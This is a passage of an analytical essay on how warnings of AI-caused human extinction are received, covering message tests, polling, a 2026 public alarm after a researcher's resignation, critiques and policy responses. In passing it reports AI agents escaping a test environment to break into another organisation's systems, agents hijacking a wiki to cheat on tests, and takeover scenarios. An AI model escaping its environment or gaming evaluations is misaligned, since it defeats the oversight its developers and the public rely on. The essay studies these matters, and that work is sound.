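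The experiments also relied on people's predictions of their own behaviour instead of observing it. The focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, and a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, considerably lowered the average for mental health.

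Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the authors present the new test as validating that work. They write in the abstract that extinction was the weakest theme in every group, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. An independent team should repeat the test and count actual signatures.

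The paper suggests that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. This explanation draws on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. The paper acknowledges that the explanation is inferred from other research and has not been tested on AI messages.

Several results make the explanation doubtful. Tannenbaum and colleagues examined three of the theory's predictions about frightening messages that mention death and found support for none. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, even though such weapons also kill many people. When focus groups discussed the dangers to children, they repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

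A simpler explanation is that people don't find extinction very likely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it less likely than AI's present harms in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. The lack of experience seems the more convincing reason, since anyone can imagine losing a job. Trippenbach and colleagues say *The Day After* succeeded in 1983 because many people still remembered bombed cities, although surveys at the time found no large shift in political opinion.

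They propose campaigning on jobs and children in the hope that the resulting laws also reduce the danger of extinction, but acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Some laws could serve both aims. If companies had to let independent auditors test an AI before release, the auditors could look for harm to teenagers as well as signs that the system deceives its makers. Money for retraining, however, would help people who lose their jobs but do nothing to prevent a takeover. Campaigners who choose this strategy should be open about their aims, because supporters who later felt misled might stop trusting them about either danger.

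### People who already expect the end of the world

Many people who read a warning about AI already have beliefs about how the world will end. Matthew Billet and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied these beliefs in more than 3,400 Americans and Canadians. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in their main American survey expected the world to end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The researchers recruited people from several religious groups to compare them, so the share among all Americans may be somewhat different.

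Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues also asked whether humans or a divine force would cause it, how much control people felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then answered questions about one type of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. The table shows the main patterns described in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026).

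| Belief about the end of the world | How people with this belief tended to respond to global risks |
|---|---|
| It is near | Saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risks as more severe |
| A divine force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
| It will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk, but also gave more support to extreme action |

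Accepting a catastrophe was most clearly connected with the belief that a divine force would cause it. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims held this belief more strongly than the other groups and were more likely to see the end as good. The researchers found the last row puzzling, since one might expect people who welcome the end to do nothing about it. Some of them may see drastic measures as part of the struggle that comes before a better world, but the survey did not test this.

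In the survey, people who expected the end soon were more supportive of action, which contradicts the idea that people who think time is short give up. Doomism could still discourage action, because doomists also think the catastrophe is unavoidable. The survey also can't show cause and effect. Believing that the end is near may make people take nuclear war more seriously, or worrying about nuclear war may convince them that the end is near.

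"Extreme action" is also an imperfect measure of support for prevention, since it included spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem and imposing martial law. People who reject martial law might still want safety tests for AI, while support for martial law might reflect the same readiness for emergency powers that worries Kemp. Because there were five types of risk, only about 280 people answered questions about each, and AI was only one example of a technological risk.

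A future experiment could measure these beliefs, then randomly assign people to see either a message about AI extinction or an unrelated one. This would show whether the same warning makes some people want to stop the danger and convinces others that a prophecy is coming true.

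## The public alarm over AI in September 2026

In September 2026, a warning of human extinction from AI reached far more people than any of the experiments had. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Polls in the following days found widespread fear and considerable support for slowing AI down. The polls can't show how much Coxon contributed to either, because worry had been rising for more than a year and his warning coincided with real break-ins by AI systems and statements from the heads of AI companies.

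### From break-ins to calls for a slowdown

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawmakers and researchers called for stricter oversight in response, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). On the weekend before Coxon resigned, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had earlier hijacked a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests. Anthropic had disclosed security incidents of its own.

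Most of the dates below come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" |
| 9 September | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% |
| 11 September | President Trump says he has no concerns about extinction |
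| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress in an essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorse it |
| 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveil a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 29 September | Trump meets AI executives at the White House |

Coxon and Hubinger were talking about future systems. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He feared AI that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Hubinger agreed about current models but added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

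The fear spread well beyond people who follow AI. In a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished, a congressman describes parents questioning him at his daughter's hockey game, and a minister in Miami describes questions at a Bible study. The report calls the view that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. It may be fringe to think extinction is certain, but more than a third of surveyed AI researchers had given extinction or something equally bad at least a 10% chance, so Hubinger's figure was not so unusual.

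### How worried were people?

For years, the polling company YouGov has asked Americans the same question about how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The table combines results from a large YouGov survey, YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and YouGov (2026).

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 2023 (20,810 adults) | 46% |
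| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern in the spring of 2026 was about as common as it had been three years earlier, after a dip in between. After Coxon's warning, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was 44%, compared with 45% in 2023. The rise among liberals is large, but it could have happened in a week or gradually over three years. YouGov had already found concern growing after March 2025.

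Other polls show that unease about AI was rising before the alarm. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In August, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern among young adults was still rising and that more of them feared losing jobs to AI.

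The most widely quoted baseline is a poll from October 2025, in which YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. SmarterArticles reports that 53% of them thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. It then cites a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this, and concludes that the alarm raised the figure.

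The two polls asked different questions, so this conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might call that a moderate risk without thinking extinction likely. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. If only the first two answers count as "likely", the total is 37%, and belief seems to have fallen since October 2025. That doesn't mean it did fall, but the apparent direction of the change depends on which answers are counted.

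The 53% also calls for caution because it fits badly with another answer from the same sample. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since the two figures add up to 114%, at least 14% of people must have called both outcomes likely. The two could both be true, because people could use an AI less intelligent than humans to do enormous harm, but many respondents may have meant only that each outcome sounded plausible.

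Questions about concern have a similar problem. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* calls YouGov's wording ambiguous. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still say she is concerned because it would be so terrible.

### Priority, policy and behaviour

Before September, fear of extinction had rarely made AI a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter could care about AI and still put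 the cost of living and health care first.

SmarterArticles adds that AI was not among the 16 worries listed in a March 2026 Gallup survey. This is weaker evidence, because people could not choose worries that were not listed. The poll results published in the week after the warning mostly covered risk and policy, so it is unclear whether voters began to rank AI higher among their concerns.

Support for regulation was already high in YouGov's spring survey, in which 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated. After the warning, 48% of people in the Politico poll favoured pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 58% of the left and 44% of the right supported a pause.

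CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes another poll, taken from 16 to 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Respondents preferred to slow it down. This is compatible with the Politico result, because someone who prefers a milder measure may still choose a pause if the only alternative is carrying on.

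There is less evidence about behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that views of the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Nate Soares, who had given the Harvard book talk in March, sold more books in a day than he usually does in a week. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, received several individual donations, including one for $40,000. Staff at a company that sells software to medical device makers decided to review all their risk management systems. Most of these actions took little effort, and none shows whether people were still paying attention a month later.

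SmarterArticles argues that belief rose while behaviour stayed the same. But its most precise evidence is a protest march of about 300 people in London on 28 February, more than six months before the warning. It also points out that people who fear AI keep using it, but this doesn't show that their fear is insincere, any more than driving to work shows that someone doesn't worry about the climate. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

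### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the warning

An experiment would change only the message, but in September 2026 several things changed at once, and the Politico poll measured the response to all of them together. AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so the danger was no longer purely hypothetical. The man giving the warning had helped to build the technology, and a senior colleague supported him in public. Four days later, the heads of the main companies called for a slowdown, and the poll began the day after that.

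The warning also came when people were already angry about AI. The Journal mentions opposition to data centres and AI-enabled surveillance cameras, and fear of losing jobs.

The alarm probably had more to do with who Coxon was, or with recent events, than with Coxon's wording, since other people had warned of extinction for years with much less effect. In March 2026 the film-maker Daniel Roher released *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the risks of AI, and was disappointed by its impact. Soares told the Journal that the message "never broke containment until now".

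An experiment could separate those two explanations. Researchers could give all participants the same warning, but tell half that it came from an employee who had resigned and the other half that it came from a campaigner. They could also have a random half of each group read about the Hugging Face break-in first. Comparing the four groups would show whether the speaker, the incident or the combination made people more willing to act.

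The alarm limits what anyone can infer from the low scores of extinction messages in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which took place before the break-ins. It shows that a warning about extinction can hold a whole country's attention when a credible insider gives it soon after a frightening incident. That attention isn't evidence that such warnings mobilise many people, because clicking on an article is much easier than campaigning for a law.

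Jobs also remained important during the alarm. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it, and that people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially likely to worry about jobs. Campaigners can't arrange for a laboratory accident or a resignation, so the test may still be a reasonable guide for weeks when neither happens.

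### A warning without a scenario

The largest public alarm about AI extinction so far began without an apocalyptic scenario, as Coxon did not explain step by step how AI would kill everyone. He later said he needed to work on this, but that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. The article offered several familiar scenarios instead.

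| Scenario | What happens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | AI gets countries to fire missiles at one another | RAND judged this impossible at present because of safeguards on the weapons |
| Engineered disease | AI helps to design a new pathogen | In RAND's version, people carry out the attack |
| Paper clips | An AI with orders to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into factories | The philosopher Nick Bostrom meant it as a thought experiment |
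| Takeover of the internet | A swarm of AI agents attacks power grids, water supplies and banks | It could kill people and cause chaos, but not end humanity |

Coxon worried most about a company losing control of AI that improves itself, and none of these describes that danger. The paper clip story comes closest, because it shows how an AI could kill people without wishing them harm. But it doesn't explain how the AI gains its power, and readers may find it too silly to take seriously. *AI 2027* had already described such a loss of control month by month.

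Hubinger's "more than 10%" came without a scenario, so critics had no steps to examine and people had to judge the warning mainly by its source. Amodei made a more definite claim. According to *Politico*, as reported by Kommersant, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue models could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Readers can check by September 2027 whether this has happened. If it hasn't, he could still say that AI had become capable of it, so the claim would be easier to score if he also named a test of that capability.

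### Was the warning an advertisement?

Some critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies sell their products. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that investors who have paid for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is powerful, and that an AI able to wipe out civilisation would surely be able to handle emails. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real, but thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends. OpenAI and Anthropic are considering selling shares to the public, perhaps at valuations of a trillion dollars. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments also help the companies recruit certain kinds of people.

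Coxon had little financial motive. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they received any shares, so he gained nothing if the company's value rose. He also asked for a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would hurt sales. According to Kommersant, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns.

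These replies are stronger for people who resign than for executives who stay. A company can sincerely want regulation and also benefit from it, for example if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Allies of the Trump administration went further and suggested that non-profits had worked with Coxon to win favourable rules. Coxon said he had consulted others who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself.

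If Serazio is right, frightening people should also make them keener on AI, but there is little sign of this among the public. Nearly half of the people in Politico's poll wanted a pause, and the Journal reported that some executives had begun to wonder whether their employees' fears would slow the use of AI at work. Investors might react differently. In any case, a company's profit from a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false.

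The science writer Philip Ball makes a better criticism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that journalists let the industry set the terms of the debate and assumed that people who build AI must know best. Researchers at Anthropic know a great deal about how their models behave in tests, but that gives them no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a rogue system or whether survivors could rebuild. Ball's headline still claims more than this argument supports, because the limits of the researchers' expertise don't show that AI is safe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

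### Does apocalyptic talk lead to violence?

In April 2026, five months before the alarm, a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. According to *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026), the suspect had written a manifesto with a list of AI leaders to kill and had earlier told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams thinks this belief led to the attack and that the industry's apocalyptic language may be making such violence more common.

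Her explanation is plausible, because someone who believes that a few people are about to kill everyone may think almost anything is justified to stop them. Abrams gives other examples, including the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs for nearly 20 years, also believed technology was leading to disaster.

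However, Abrams chose these cases because they were violent, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, or about 100 million adults, said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone. Billet and colleagues found support for extreme action among people who expected the end soon, but for measures such as martial law, not attacks by individuals.

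A very small effect could still matter. Suppose alarming talk raised the chance that a believer commits an attack in a given year from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 10 million. Among 100 million believers, expected attacks would rise from two to ten a year. No opinion survey could detect such a change, so researchers would have to count attacks and threats over many years and compare them with the amount of apocalyptic coverage. They would also have to allow for other motives, such as anger about lost jobs.

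Abrams recommends talking about AI with "facts and not fear". This advice is hard to follow for someone who believes the facts are frightening, and hiding a danger could destroy public trust. It would be more practical for people who give warnings to condemn violence and say which peaceful actions might help. The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s also warned of human extinction, and its supporters mostly marched and voted. A doomist message is more likely to lead to violence, because people who hear that politics can't prevent a catastrophe have less reason to rely on politics.

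### Which policies followed the alarm?

Several proposals that became prominent in September were older than Coxon's warning, though the alarm may have helped them get more attention. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman at the hockey game, had already introduced bills to increase oversight of AI. Anthropic had called for slower development worldwide by early July, when Abrams criticised the language of its post. Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

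The companies' joint support for a slowdown came afterwards. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Trump had been calling fears of extinction a hoax earlier that month. The alarm probably made the accord more urgent for both sides, although the summer's break-ins had given them a reason to act anyway.

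The companies may find it hard to slow down together without a law. Kommersant points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their products, American courts might treat the agreement as illegal collusion between competitors.
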